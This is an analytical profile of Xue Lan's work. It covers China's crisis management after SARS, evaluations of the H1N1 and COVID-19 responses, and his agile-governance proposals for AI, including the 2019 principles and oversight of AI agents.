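# Xue Lan on crisis management, risk governance and artificial intelligence

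## SARS and the emergency system China built after it, 2003 to 2008

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who has studied how the Chinese government handles epidemics, accidents and other emergencies, and who now chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance. Xue's work on emergencies took shape around SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new infectious lung disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the national emergency system that the government built in the following years. Xue's recent writing on AI uses some of the vocabulary of that period, including early warning, unlikely but very large harms, and ministries that have to act together. The work on AI did not necessarily grow out of the work on emergencies, because Xue also brought to it a long record in science and technology policy.

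According to Tsinghua University's official profile, *XUE Lan*, Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, taught at George Washington University, returned to China in 1996 and was dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018. The earliest publications it lists, from 1997 to 2002, are about innovation, the globalisation of research and the knowledge economy. His first book on crises came out in May 2003, in the middle of the SARS epidemic.

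### Emergency, crisis and risk

China's Emergency Response Law of 2007 defines an emergency broadly. According to *The Disaster and Emergency Management System in China* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2016), the term covers any sudden natural disaster, accident, public health incident or social safety incident that has caused or might cause serious social damage and that calls for emergency measures. The words "might cause" allow officials to act before anyone has been harmed.

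A crisis is something narrower, defined by threat, urgency and uncertainty. In *China's Management of Environmental Crises*, the political scientist Suttmeier (2011) takes these three components from the research literature. A flood on a river that floods every few years brings threat and urgency, but officials know what a flood does and can follow a plan they wrote beforehand. In a crisis they do not know what is causing the harm, how it will develop or what their own measures will do. Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, two American scholars whom Suttmeier cites, argue that prepared routines can then be useless or even damaging. Officials first need to establish what is going on, which is called sense-making. An organisation has to be capable of both routine and crisis response, which is hard because the first depends on discipline and the second on improvisation.

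Risk, in the usual technical sense, is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its impact. Invented figures show how the product can differ from intuition. Suppose floods in a province have a 50 per cent chance each year of killing 20 people, and a new epidemic has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. The expected loss is 10 deaths a year from floods (0.5 × 20) and 100 from the epidemic (0.001 × 100,000). Halving the chance of the epidemic would save 50 expected lives a year, five times as many as perfect flood protection. Yet an official who stays in post for ten years has about a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the epidemic, and so of seeing no visible result from money spent on preventing it.

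Suttmeier describes a fundamental conundrum for crisis management. Spending on an unlikely event looks like a poor use of scarce resources, especially in a developing country, but the losses when it happens can be staggering. Weighing the spending against those losses also requires a probability, and there may be no good way to estimate one for a threat that nobody has met before.

### What SARS exposed

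Fu's case study in *SARS and Beyond* begins with a villager in Foshan, Guangdong province, who fell ill with SARS on 16 November 2002 and whose fever persisted through a variety of treatments. Five months later, official figures still badly understated the outbreak in Beijing. The Health Ministry counted 22 patients in the city, but Mulvenon recounts in the *China Leadership Monitor* that the doctor Jiang Yanyong told *Time* magazine there were at least 120 in three of its military hospitals. On 18 April 2003 the leadership reversed course and ordered officials to stop concealing the extent of the outbreak.

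Beyond false reporting, Suttmeier lists problems with coordination between agencies, between Beijing and the provinces, and between civilian and military authorities, as well as with expert advice and public information. He reports that Xue and the Tsinghua-trained scholar Zhong Kaibin later distinguished SARS from floods, droughts, earthquakes and typhoons, for which the responsible agencies already had usable plans. SARS was unfamiliar and revealed the limits of the system's "cognitive capabilities". Officials did not yet understand the disease well enough to choose the right plan.

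The health system was also weak before the virus arrived. *Public Health Emergency Command System of China* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of clinics and epidemic prevention stations that offered basic care but could not handle large emergencies. From the mid-1980s, market reforms pushed these institutions towards clinical treatment and paid services and away from prevention. In serious emergencies, the central leadership took direct charge and mobilised the army if necessary. Suttmeier illustrates this older approach with the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, when the government sent 100,000 troops but had no specialised disaster agency or professional rescue teams. By one estimate, local people saved about 80 per cent of those rescued.

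### The book of May 2003

Xue, Zhang and Zhong put such failures in a wider context in *Crisis Management in China: Challenges of the Transition*, which Tsinghua University Press published in Chinese in May 2003 and Springer published in English in 2022. They argue that crises are a problem of China's transition and that the country should not treat them as unrelated misfortunes. The book then covers the strategic design of crisis management, the institutions it requires and how Chinese officials make decisions in a crisis.

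Suttmeier gives his own account of why a society in transition has more crises, and it fits the book's thesis. He thanks Xue and Zhong for comments on his chapter. He argues that industry, large cities and powerful technologies create new hazards, while old ones such as floods and earthquakes remain. Rapid growth damages the environment, which causes further emergencies. Market reform removed many of the guarantees that citizens had under socialism, which made them more conscious of the risks they ran. Institutions changed more slowly than any of this, so the government faces more frequent crises and a more anxious public with an apparatus it designed for a different economy. If he is right, mobilising people afresh for each disaster is no longer enough, and the state needs a permanent capacity to prepare and coordinate.

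The dates suggest that the research began before SARS became a national emergency. The book appeared within about six weeks of the leadership's reversal on 18 April. Three authors could hardly have conceived, researched and printed a study of national crisis institutions in that time, although they could have added material on the epidemic. If the research did begin earlier, SARS gave an existing project its audience and its most powerful example. In 2003 Xue also published an article with Zhang on the rule of law under the impact of SARS, and another with Zhu Qin on the American system for public health emergencies.

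### Sorting emergencies by type, level and stage

A permanent emergency system needs a way to settle who is in charge before an emergency happens. Xue and Zhong addressed this problem in a 2005 article in *Chinese Public Administration*. Its title, as listed by Tsinghua's Center for Crisis Management Research, describes the classification of emergencies by type, level and stage as the management basis of the emergency system.

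The type of an emergency determines which ministry has the relevant knowledge and should lead. Wang and colleagues, who cite the 2005 article, describe the arrangement as it stood in 2016:

| Type | Examples | Bodies that could lead |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Earthquakes, floods | Ministry of Civil Affairs, Ministry of Water Resources, China Seismological Bureau |
| Accident | Transport accidents, radiation, pollution | State Forestry Administration for forest fires, Ministry of Environmental Protection for pollution |
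| Public health incident | Infectious disease, unsafe food | National Health and Family Planning Commission |
| Social safety incident | Terrorist attacks, riots | Ministry of Public Security |

The boundaries between the types are partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues note that some scholars treat economic crises, such as energy shortages and financial collapses, as a separate type, while the official plans place them under social safety. The national plan that replaced the 2005 one two decades later keeps the four official types, according to Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

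Emergencies have four grades, from ordinary to extremely serious, based on the damage and the extent of the effects. The grade determines how high up the hierarchy the decision goes. The county government at the scene acts first and reports upwards. If it cannot control the damage, the next level takes over. If an emergency crosses a boundary between two jurisdictions, the government above both is responsible for it. For an extremely serious emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on the response and sets up a national command. In the bilingual text of the law from the international Red Cross federation (IFRC, 2021), the clause on the four grades covers natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents, but does not mention social safety incidents.

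The stage of an emergency determines what the responsible body should do. The official system has four stages: prevention and preparedness, surveillance and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A health ministry needs different powers and staff to watch for unusual pneumonia than to isolate patients, even though the type of emergency is the same.

If SARS returned, the health authorities would lead the response under this scheme, because it is an infectious disease. China CDC's *Grading of public health emergencies* places SARS cases with a tendency to spread further at the highest level, so the State Council would take command. The criterion is spread, with no minimum number of deaths, so the national response could begin while the toll was still low. In the spring of 2003, officials had to work out much of this during the epidemic.

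An accident in December 2003 showed how the standard reporting procedure could delay news to local government. A gas well in Kaixian county, near Chongqing, blew out and released hydrogen sulphide over 28 villages. The drilling company was state-owned and ranked too high for the county to supervise, so the news went first to the Chongqing municipal government. The county government, which was closest to the victims, learned of the blowout an hour and a half after it began. More than 200 people died. Suttmeier doubts that the county could have done much more, since it lacked the equipment to enter the area safely and most residents had no telephone. Still, the 2007 law adopts what it terms territorial management, which requires the county where an emergency happens to act at once and allows it to bypass its superiors when reporting, if necessary.

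Sorting emergencies by type depends on someone first recognising the event. A cluster of strange pneumonias is harder to recognise than an earthquake, and an earthquake that ruptures a chemical plant belongs to two types at once. The scheme works best for what Howitt and Leonard call routine emergencies. In a true crisis, officials have to work out much of what is happening before the categories can help them.

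### One plan and three institutions

The wider framework is called "one plan and three institutions". It consists of contingency plans, organisational structure, operating mechanisms and law. In *中国应急管理的演化历程与当前趋势*, a short history of Chinese emergency management, Tong (2018) writes that the government built the four parts in that order. This is true of the system as a whole, but in public health the law came early. The State Council issued regulations on health emergencies on 12 May 2003, during the epidemic.

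Emergency plans state in advance who does what. By the end of 2005 the central government had an overall plan, 25 plans for particular kinds of emergency and 80 for individual departments, according to Wang and colleagues, and by 2007 most or all provinces, cities and counties had their own. The cabinet made the overall plan public in January 2006. China Daily's *Emergency response guidelines announced* (2006) reported that officials had to report major emergencies to the State Council within four hours and that warnings would run on a colour scale from red to blue. The four-hour rule was a direct response to the concealment of SARS in 2003. China Daily also mentions contaminated drinking water, bird flu and mine accidents in the months before the announcement, so SARS was not the only motive for the plan.

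Organisational structure means the standing bodies and their lines of command. According to Suttmeier, the government set up a national emergency management office within the State Council in December 2005, along with four committees for natural disasters, work safety, food safety and public security. Wang and colleagues date the office to 2006. The office had to coordinate the agencies involved and make sure they kept their plans up to date. Local governments copied the arrangement.

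Operating mechanisms are the procedures that connect these bodies during an emergency. They cover monitoring and early warning, reporting, decision-making, public information, risk assessment and restoration. When the structure gives both the health ministry and a province a role, the mechanisms specify which of them calls the other, when, and with what information. The worst gaps that SARS had revealed were in these procedures. Such procedures are probably also the hardest part of the system to create by decree, since agencies may not share bad news even when a written procedure requires it.

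Laws make the rest of the emergency system binding. The Emergency Response Law of 30 August 2007 required the state to maintain the system and governments at every level to prepare plans. By 2016 China had more than 60 laws and sets of regulations on the four types of emergency.

Tong judges the framework basically workable and suited to Chinese conditions, but finds that it had no stated goals, so nobody could measure whether it was succeeding. Tong also argues that its aim of covering every kind of hazard was hard to reconcile with its aim of covering every stage of each one.

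### Xue's part in the reforms

Many officials and scholars built this system, and the evidence for Xue's own contribution is uneven. The best-known episode is a lecture to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on 28 April 2003, ten days after the leadership changed course. The Center for Crisis Management Research lists the lecture first among the events in its brochure, but that does not establish that it was about how to handle a crisis.

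The subject was more likely science and technology. CCTV's *Chronology of China's fight against SARS since April 20 (10)* (2003) records that Hu Jintao, the party leader, used the session to urge reliance on science and technology against the epidemic. The usual timetable also supports this reading. According to Lu (2007), *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, a party office chose the topics and research teams normally had three months to prepare. This topic would therefore have been chosen around the end of January, well before the leadership treated SARS as a national emergency. The session was also the only one of the first 43 with three lecturers instead of two. The third may have been added late to speak about SARS, but that is a guess.

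A lecture of this kind was not private advice either, because teams wrote the texts, party officials approved them, and the speakers went through two or three full rehearsals. Lu considers the sessions more useful for signalling and carrying out policy than for making it. The invitation does show that Xue had standing with the leadership in the spring of 2003, perhaps as much for his work on technology policy as for his work on crises.

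Xue's co-authors are the clearest link between the Tsinghua group and the new rules. According to the biographies in the English edition of the 2003 book, Zhong helped draft the overall plan of 2005 and the Emergency Response Law of 2007, the year he received his doctorate from Tsinghua. Zhang Qiang was on the task force that launched the national emergency management system. Xue joined the State Council's expert group on emergency management, which Shan Chunchang, a former deputy head of the national work safety agency, came to chair.

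Tsinghua founded the Center for Crisis Management Research in 2004, and Xue later served as its chief scientist. By its own account, premiers and vice-premiers endorsed its consultancy reports. The membership of its academic committee shows that Xue's thinking about risk had roots in American policy analysis as well as in China's experience of SARS. Members included Howitt and Eric Stern, one of the scholars behind the definition of crisis as threat, urgency and uncertainty. Baruch Fischhoff and Granger Morgan, who also served on it, worked on risk and decisions in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Engineering and Public Policy, and Xue's doctorate was in engineering and public policy.

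### From response to prevention

Most of the new system dealt with emergencies that had already begun. Suttmeier reports that research increasingly favoured spending beforehand on prevention, on reducing damage and on preparing to recover. His example is the well blowout at Kaixian. The company had removed a valve meant to prevent blowouts. The authorities had not required a safety assessment, which would have cost an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 dollars, or enforced the rule against homes within the zone around the well. Keeping the valve, requiring the assessment or enforcing the rule might have done more than a faster telephone call after the blowout.

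Xue's work began to move from crisis to risk early. The centre lists a *Report on China Urban Risk Management* by Xue from 2005, two years after the book on crisis management, and its projects under Xue came to include a critical risk assessment and prevention plan for Beijing's emergency command centre. While a crisis manager can wait for the alarm, someone who governs risk has to look for hazards, estimate them, and persuade a ministry or a company to pay for reducing a harm that may never occur. Command structures are of limited use for this work.

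The government was slower to extend emergency management beyond response. In 2011, Suttmeier found that the broader approach was taking root in China but that progress in applying it had been "quite mixed". Five years later, Wang and colleagues found that most of the accessible plans still concentrated on response, with much less on surveillance, risk assessment or recovery, and they could not tell which department was supposed to coordinate the work before and after an emergency. In 2018, Tong still described the extension as a future trend.

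## Lessons from H1N1, later disasters and COVID-19, 2009 to 2021

China's post-SARS emergency system faced its first pandemic in 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza broke out in Mexico and spread around the world within weeks. Xue later evaluated the Chinese response with Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). Their book appeared in Chinese in 2014 and in English in 2018. In *Evaluation Findings and Policy Suggestions*, Xue and Zeng (2018) list the five aspects of the response they judged: strategies, systems and mechanisms, emergency measures, costs and benefits, and the opinions of patients, the public and others.

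### Acting without knowing how deadly H1N1 was

The Chinese government set up its H1N1 command on 27 April 2009, before mainland China had any known cases. IANPHI's *2009 H1N1 Influenza Response in China*, a set of slides by the director of the China CDC, describes a body of 33 departments under the Ministry of Health, with eight working groups and a committee of experts. This was the first joint prevention and control mechanism, through which Chinese ministries coordinate their response to epidemics.

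Officials knew by then that the virus was new and passed easily between people, but not how many of those infected would die. SARS had killed about one in ten known patients, and a disease that deadly could justify measures that would be absurd against ordinary flu. The government chose containment, which meant screening travellers at the border, isolating every patient and quarantining all close contacts.

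Xue and Zeng (2018) recount in *China's Prevention and Control and Policy Changes to the Influenza A (H1N1)* that the first patient in China had flown from Mexico to Hong Kong by way of Shanghai, and that Hong Kong found the case on 1 May. Within days the authorities had traced the 166 passengers from the Mexico flight who stayed in China and quarantined them in 18 provinces. None had the virus. Sichuan province reported the first mainland case on 11 May.

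Evidence about severity came slowly and was hard to interpret. The telephone survey *Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices (KAP) related to the Pandemic (H1N1) 2009* gives 44,981 confirmed cases and six deaths in China by the end of October, or one death for every 7,500 cases. A month later there were 92,904 cases and 200 deaths, or one for every 465. The virus may not have become more dangerous in November, because deaths come some time after infection and laboratories confirm a smaller share of mild cases once an epidemic is large. Still, an official who relied on the October ratio of deaths to confirmed cases would have been wrong by a factor of 16 within weeks. Both ratios were far below that for SARS.

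*Was Mandatory Quarantine Necessary in China for Controlling the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic?* estimates that mandatory quarantine considerably delayed the peak in Beijing, which would have been 5.6 times higher without it. Quarantine did not reduce the number of people who would eventually catch the virus, because those who escaped it at first could still catch it later. The study rates the policy's overall economic effectiveness as low.

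Such a delay is worthwhile only if the government uses the time. China used it to develop a vaccine, and was the first developing country to produce and administer one. A lower peak also matters more where hospitals are weak. In *Evaluations from Different Parties on Influenza A (H1N1) Prevention and Control* (2018), Xue and Zeng give China's weaker medical care as a reason for holding the first line of defence longer than richer countries did. They add that containment takes a lot of money and labour and stops being efficient once the virus is spreading within the country.

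The government was slow to relax its containment measures. The China CDC slides date the first phase of containment from 25 April to 10 July. *Comparing the H1N1 Crises and Responses in the US and China* (2010), a working paper from the Singapore research school RSIS, says aggressive containment lasted until September. It rates this policy below the American policy of mitigation, which accepted that the virus would spread and concentrated on preparing hospitals. It attributes the Chinese choice partly to politics and worst-case thinking. Planning for the worst case was reasonable in late April, when nobody could rule it out. By the end of August, at most six people in China had died of the disease, and the case for the same measures was much weaker.

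China spent nearly 400 million yuan, about 60 million dollars at the time, on testing specimens and expanding its influenza monitoring network to 411 laboratories, according to *An Evaluation of China's Influenza A (H1N1) Emergency Response Measures* (Xue and Zeng, 2018). That sum excludes the costs of quarantine, treatment and lost work, which are harder to quantify.

### What the evaluation found

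To gauge opinion, the evaluators commissioned door-to-door interviews with 3,262 residents nationwide and telephoned 893 patients and 646 of their close contacts in Beijing, Fujian and Henan. They also surveyed 519 staff at 31 disease control agencies and 243 medical staff at 29 hospitals, interviewed World Health Organization (WHO) officials in Beijing and reviewed the foreign press.

Almost 92 per cent of the public were satisfied with the central government's response and 85 per cent with their local government's. Satisfaction was lower, at 65 per cent, among patients, who had lived under the strictest measures, although 93 per cent of them thought the measures necessary. Only 42 per cent of patients thought the measures fair, but 7 per cent thought them unfair and most of the rest were neutral.

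These figures are weak evidence on whether containment was the right policy, because people gave their opinions after the epidemic had turned out to be mild, and only 36 per cent of the public knew that the joint mechanism existed. The evaluation's independence is also questionable. The publisher presents the book by Xue and Zeng as third-party work, but Zeng belonged to the China CDC, one of the main agencies in the response.

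The professionals' answers are more useful because they distinguish between stages of the epidemic. The table gives the percentage of hospital staff who rated the measures favourably on each criterion.

| Measures were | Imported cases | Few domestic cases | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | 93 | 91 | 85 |
| Necessary | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| Rational | 84 | 87 | 91 |
| Feasible | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Sustainable | 70 | 79 | 85 |
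| Comprehensive | 70 | 76 | 83 |

As the government learned about the virus, staff found the measures easier to justify and keep up but became less satisfied with the timing. Among disease control staff, 81 per cent said managing close contacts had been necessary only in the early days. Only 44 per cent thought H1N1 had ever needed the controls for Class A diseases, the strictest legal category, but 85 per cent approved of when the government dropped those controls. The WHO office in Beijing judged the move from containment to mitigation somewhat slower than elsewhere and the cost of containment rather high.

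Xue and Zeng conclude from these answers that the government should reconsider when it adjusts its measures and make future ones fairer and easier to sustain. They also think it should reconsider the rule requiring higher authorities to confirm each diagnosis, which almost 40 per cent of respondents thought unnecessary. A fifth of disease control staff opposed expanding the monitoring network, and some argued that a few representative sites would be enough and that the country could not sustain the rest after the epidemic. Xue and Zeng leave open how much monitoring to pay for in years without an epidemic.

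Foreign reactions were mixed. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, called the treatment of Mexican citizens discriminatory, and several American newspapers described the quarantines as excessive. An American teacher who had been quarantined told the *New York Times* in November that the Chinese measures no longer seemed so extreme compared with those the United States was then taking.

### Why agencies fail to see the same crisis

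During H1N1 the warning came from abroad, and every ministry knew what the emergency was. A crisis is harder to manage when each organisation sees only part of it and nobody has yet identified it. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Lu and Xue (2016) study this problem as one of joint sense-making, the process by which several organisations reach a shared understanding of a crisis as it unfolds. From several recent crises in China, they identify four obstacles: low professionalisation, plans that do not match events, a lack of accountability and a lack of unified leadership.

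A hypothetical outbreak shows how each obstacle could hinder the response. A hospital admits four people with an unusual pneumonia, a market inspector notices sick animals, and a neighbouring city treats a traveller with the same symptoms. If the emergency office employs general administrators on short postings, nobody there may realise that the three reports are connected. If the written plan covers only known diseases, staff will classify the cases as the closest known disease and follow the wrong procedure. An inspector who is not held accountable for failing to report the sick animals has little reason to risk a false alarm. If the health bureau and the market regulator disagree about what is happening, they need someone with authority over both to settle it.

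Xue's 2005 classification helps officials only once they know what they are facing, so events that do not match plans are a problem for it. Having a plan can also make officials falsely confident that they know what they are facing.

Whether better accountability helps also depends on what officials are punished for. If superiors punish them for the harm an outbreak causes, they have a motive to hide the outbreak, as happened in 2003. Punishing them for late or false reports gives them a motive to disclose it, but only if honest false alarms go unpunished.

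China's disease surveillance was tested again in 2013, when a bird flu virus, H7N9, began to infect people. *Early response to the emergence of influenza A(H7N9) virus in humans* uses the outbreak to examine what the investments made after SARS had achieved. It recommends strengthening surveillance and response further and publishing risk assessments promptly.

Xue and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018 the workforce of China's disease control centres shrank by 3.9 per cent and their number of practising physicians fell by 10.8 per cent, while general hospitals grew by 64.3 per cent. The centres' share of health spending fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

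### The 2019 lecture and the 2020 address

In 2018 the government created the Ministry of Emergency Management. Paltemaa (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes it as an attempt to combine scattered offices into one body with a permanent command structure and professional staff. The change partly addressed the criticisms in the 2016 article, mainly for natural disasters and accidents, while the health authorities remained responsible for epidemics.

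In November 2019, the Politburo held its nineteenth collective study session, on China's emergency management system and capacity. Xue gave the lecture, according to Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College. Xue's 2003 Politburo lecture was probably about science and technology, so the 2019 lecture is much stronger evidence that the leadership saw Xue as an authority on emergencies. In December 2019, patients in Wuhan began to fall ill with COVID-19.

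On 2 June 2020, Xi Jinping, the party leader, held a symposium of experts in the Great Hall of the People. Xue spoke about using the response to COVID-19 as an opportunity to improve the national system for public health emergencies, and Wang Chenguang, also of Tsinghua, spoke about public health law. Xi called early monitoring and warning the most pressing task in public health and asked for better training of local health workers. Xue's subject overlaps with Xi's remarks, but this does not show that Xue influenced him, since Xi had already set out the same five areas of reform to delegates from Hubei province on 24 May.

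### Command during SARS, H1N1 and COVID-19

The 2021 paper on public health command gives the fullest statement of Xue's views on the system after COVID-19. Xue's six co-authors included Zhong, who co-wrote the 2003 book, and Lu, who co-wrote the sense-making study and is listed in the 2021 paper as Lyu. The paper compares the command arrangements for the three epidemics. It contains little about the SARS headquarters itself, but *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* gives the timing.

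| Epidemic | Central command | When it began | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | National control and prevention headquarters | In spring 2003, after the disease had reached 26 provinces | Temporary task force |
| H1N1 | Joint mechanism under the Ministry of Health | 27 April 2009, two weeks before the first mainland case | 33 and later 38 departments, eight working groups, an expert committee |
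| COVID-19 | Joint mechanism under the National Health Commission, with a party leading group above it | 20 to 25 January 2020, after officials had confirmed spread between people | 32 departments, an expert group, a central team in Wuhan |

The H1N1 command was the quickest because other countries had already detected the disease. It was therefore a thorough test of coordination but hardly tested detection. Xue and colleagues nearly make this point when they write that the experience was valuable for later epidemics, "especially foreign epidemics".

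Premier Li Keqiang headed the party leading group for COVID-19, which worked under the Politburo's Standing Committee. Paltemaa argues that such a group always stands behind the State Council's command in a serious emergency and gives the emergency authorities their power. Plans and laws that describe only the government bodies therefore do not show where the largest decisions are made.

Xue and colleagues find four weaknesses in this system. The first is unclear authority. A centralised, politically driven command moved people and supplies fast, but as the pandemic went on, departments, regions and levels of government could not tell where their responsibilities ended. The joint mechanism was also temporary. It started with an epidemic and dissolved afterwards, so it accumulated little experience, and neither the laws nor the plans clearly defined its status. Cooperation sometimes stayed,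 in the paper's phrase, "at the discourse level".

Experts also lacked a regular channel for giving advice. No specific rules governed their selection, and the group advising on COVID-19 had no proper connection to the existing national advisory committee on health emergencies. Members of the group did not fully share information with one another. For this last point the paper draws on a review of joint sense-making by Lyu and others, which directly links research by Xue's group on that subject to its advice on command.

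The remaining weakness, high cost and slow adjustment, led the seven authors to question zero tolerance, China's best-known COVID-19 policy, which aimed to stamp out every chain of infection. They credit it with a key role in stopping domestic spread. But new variants kept emerging, and even herd immunity through vaccination could not eradicate the virus. Each round of testing and quarantine cost as much as the one before, and the virus was sure to return, so the strategy faced diminishing returns "epidemiologically, politically, economically, and diplomatically".

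H1N1 had raised the same problem on a much smaller scale. In both epidemics, strict measures made most sense at the start, but the command that could impose them quickly was poor at withdrawing them. COVID-19 was far deadlier, however, and relaxing measures early would have killed many more people. The paper recommended measures in proportion to each stage of an epidemic and a faster change between concentrated and decentralised power, but it did not call for an immediate end to zero tolerance. Paltemaa recounts that the campaign ended in practice at the end of 2022, after protests and economic disruption, without any official announcement.

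Xue and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Give the joint mechanism a definite place in law, with stated functions and membership, and work out how it should operate in towns and villages.
- Set clear standards for grading warnings and responses, connect the two, and revise the laws on infectious disease and emergency response.
- Create a national pool of experts, including economists and social scientists as well as doctors, give them the information they need and protect them from excessive administrative interference.
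- Let the central government mobilise resources and settle major questions, and leave specific decisions to local governments on the front line.
- Work with the WHO and other countries on reform, training and shared data.

The fourth recommendation seems to conflict with the 2016 finding that the system lacked unified leadership. The two are compatible if they apply to different tasks. Someone has to combine reports from many agencies into one picture, but a county with an unexplained outbreak should not have to wait for that person's permission to act.

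### The late alarm in Wuhan

The most serious criticism of the system, which China built because of a concealed outbreak of a new lung disease, is that it did not warn of another one in time 17 years later. *Overcoming COVID-19 in China despite shortcomings of the public health system* finds that the electronic reporting system for infectious diseases, which China had developed after SARS, did not work properly in the first phase of the epidemic. The China CDC started a second-level emergency response on 6 January 2020 and raised it to the first level on 15 January, but the government paid almost no attention to either.

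Other assessments reach similar conclusions. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Evaluation of China's public health system response to COVID-19*, praise the state's power to mobilise resources but list insufficient alerts and inefficient reporting to higher levels among its failures. *Study on the Experience of Public Health System Construction* concludes that information about the virus was not disclosed promptly at first. According to the chronology in *Coordination and modularization*, the National Health Commission first proposed a coordinating mechanism on 14 January, but the mechanism formally began work only on 21 January, the day after the party leader and the premier intervened.

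In the SARS outbreak, five months passed between the first known patient and the leadership's decision in 2003 to stop the concealment. The comparable delay in 2020 was under two months, but the newer virus spread much faster, so each week of delay did more harm.

Xue comes closest to an explanation in the 2021 paper. He and his colleagues write that too much emphasis on moving power upwards weakens the initiative and accountability of localities and departments, and leads some of them to respond poorly in the early stages of a major health emergency. The passage does not name Wuhan, and it is the joint view of seven authors. It is still a pointed criticism from someone who had so recently lectured the Politburo on emergency management, because it attributes slow local action to the design of the system rather than to a few timid officials.

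The explanation covers only part of what went wrong. Local passivity cannot explain what happened to the China CDC's alerts, since the agency is national and did act. It had little influence over decision-makers, a problem closer to the same paper's point about experts and professional agencies. Paltemaa points to a further cause, which is that official communication during disasters in China serves largely to manage public opinion, and the authorities typically hide the real casualty figures. A better database or a legal basis for the joint mechanism would not remove that incentive.

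Later research suggests the older weaknesses persisted. *Evidence-based evaluation and optimization paths of public health emergency response plans*, published in late 2025, finds fragmented responsibilities and reliance on single monitoring channels across H1N1, H7N9 and COVID-19. *Indicator system for regional public health emergency response capacity* finds that provincial capacity generally rose between 2013 and 2021. Preparation remained well behind response and recovery, although the gap had narrowed since the emergency ministry was created in 2018.

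## Agile governance for a technology that outpaces its rules, 2017 onward

Xue was already working on rules for AI when COVID-19 appeared. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in 2017, and in speeches that Geopolitechs (2024) translated, Xue points out that the plan called for attention to AI's risks as well as its growth. In February 2019 the government created an expert committee to address the legal and ethical issues, according to Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019). Xue chairs the committee. He is also dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum on internet policy, lists him on its leadership panel in *Mr. Lan Xue*.

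These posts do not show which of Xue's specialisms the government wanted. Fudan University's profile lists his research fields as public policy, science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance. It also lists a seat on an OECD advisory board for science, technology and innovation. His work on innovation was probably the more obvious qualification for a committee on a new technology.

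### The 2019 principles

The committee issued eight principles for AI on 17 June 2019. Most concern human welfare, fairness, inclusion, privacy, shared responsibility and open collaboration. Two are closer to risk governance. Under the fifth, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as "secure/safe and controllable", AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise and trace what they do. The translation uses both "secure" and "safe" because a single Chinese word covers both meanings.

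The eighth principle, agile governance, is that those involved should respect the way AI develops, deal with risks while promoting innovation, and apply the principles over the whole life of a product. They should also keep studying the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future. The committee's Chinese text differs slightly from the English translation. In the Chinese, risks should come to light promptly, a word missing from the English, and AI should benefit humanity, where the English has "society".

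The principles set no deadlines or penalties and name no agency to enforce them. The sentence about more advanced AI may also have reflected little urgency in 2019. Xue recalled in 2024 that in 2020 some technical experts still thought it too early to discuss governance, and that he and others were less concerned about artificial general intelligence then.

### Why careful rules arrive late

In Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* (2026), recorded that June at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, Kaiser Kuo interviews Xue. Kuo begins with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to develop faster than the rules for it. Xue thinks AI makes this problem unusually severe because new frontier models, which once came out about every half year, now sometimes come out within weeks, and because AI affects almost every part of life, whereas biotechnology affects only some sectors.

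Xue then describes how a conscientious regulator normally works. Officials review all the evidence and try to draft comprehensive, accurate rules. Experts and stakeholders examine the draft, and it goes through due process, but by the time this is finished the technology has changed.

Suppose a ministry needs two years to complete a rule, and the leading company replaces its best model every three months. Eight new models will have come out before the rule takes effect. If the ministry finishes in three months, only one will have come out, but its staff will have had an eighth of the time to find mistakes in the rule. The faster rule is better only if officials later correct it and the harm it allows in the meantime is not permanent.

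Agile governance therefore begins with a change of mindset, in which regulators stop trying to cover everything and get every detail right, and instead move quickly.

Agile governance also requires a different relationship with companies. Xue objects to the idea that regulators and companies are enemies in a game of cat and mouse. In his 2024 speeches, he describes a "mutual ignorance" in which companies may not know what worries the government, and the government may not know what risks a new system brings. An inspector who does not know what is dangerous about a model cannot write a useful list of things to inspect. The argument is strongest when neither side has the information. Where a company knows about a danger and would lose money by admitting it, a cooperative regulator may learn less than a suspicious one.

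Xue also prefers light tools. In 2024 Xue encouraged companies to regulate themselves and suggested learning from civil aviation and nuclear power. Both industries regulate themselves under strict safety law, so they do not show that self-regulation can replace such law. Xue also said that misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse can cost far more than the harm. Taken literally, this would mean that some prevention is not worth paying for. It is a better argument for cheap precautions that companies can build in than for having the state inspect everything.

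By March 2026 Xue was applying the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he told a forum in Beijing that researchers had examined 3,984 add-on skills for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, and found security problems in 36.8 per cent of them. A rule about what a model may write does little to stop an agent from misusing someone's files, so Xue wanted regulators to shift their focus from the safety of content to the safety of behaviour. He also wanted them to replace fixed controls with "dynamic" boundaries, including limits on each agent's permissions, continuous monitoring and a way for people to intervene.

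### The generative AI rules of 2023

One of the rules Xue cites, the 2023 measures on generative AI, shows how fast Chinese regulators can work. China already had rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI creates or alters. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains that these rules required labels on such media and made providers responsible for personal information in their training data. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could do much more than make images and avatars. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules in April 2023, with a shorter public comment period than usual. China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) dates the final version to 10 July, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release.

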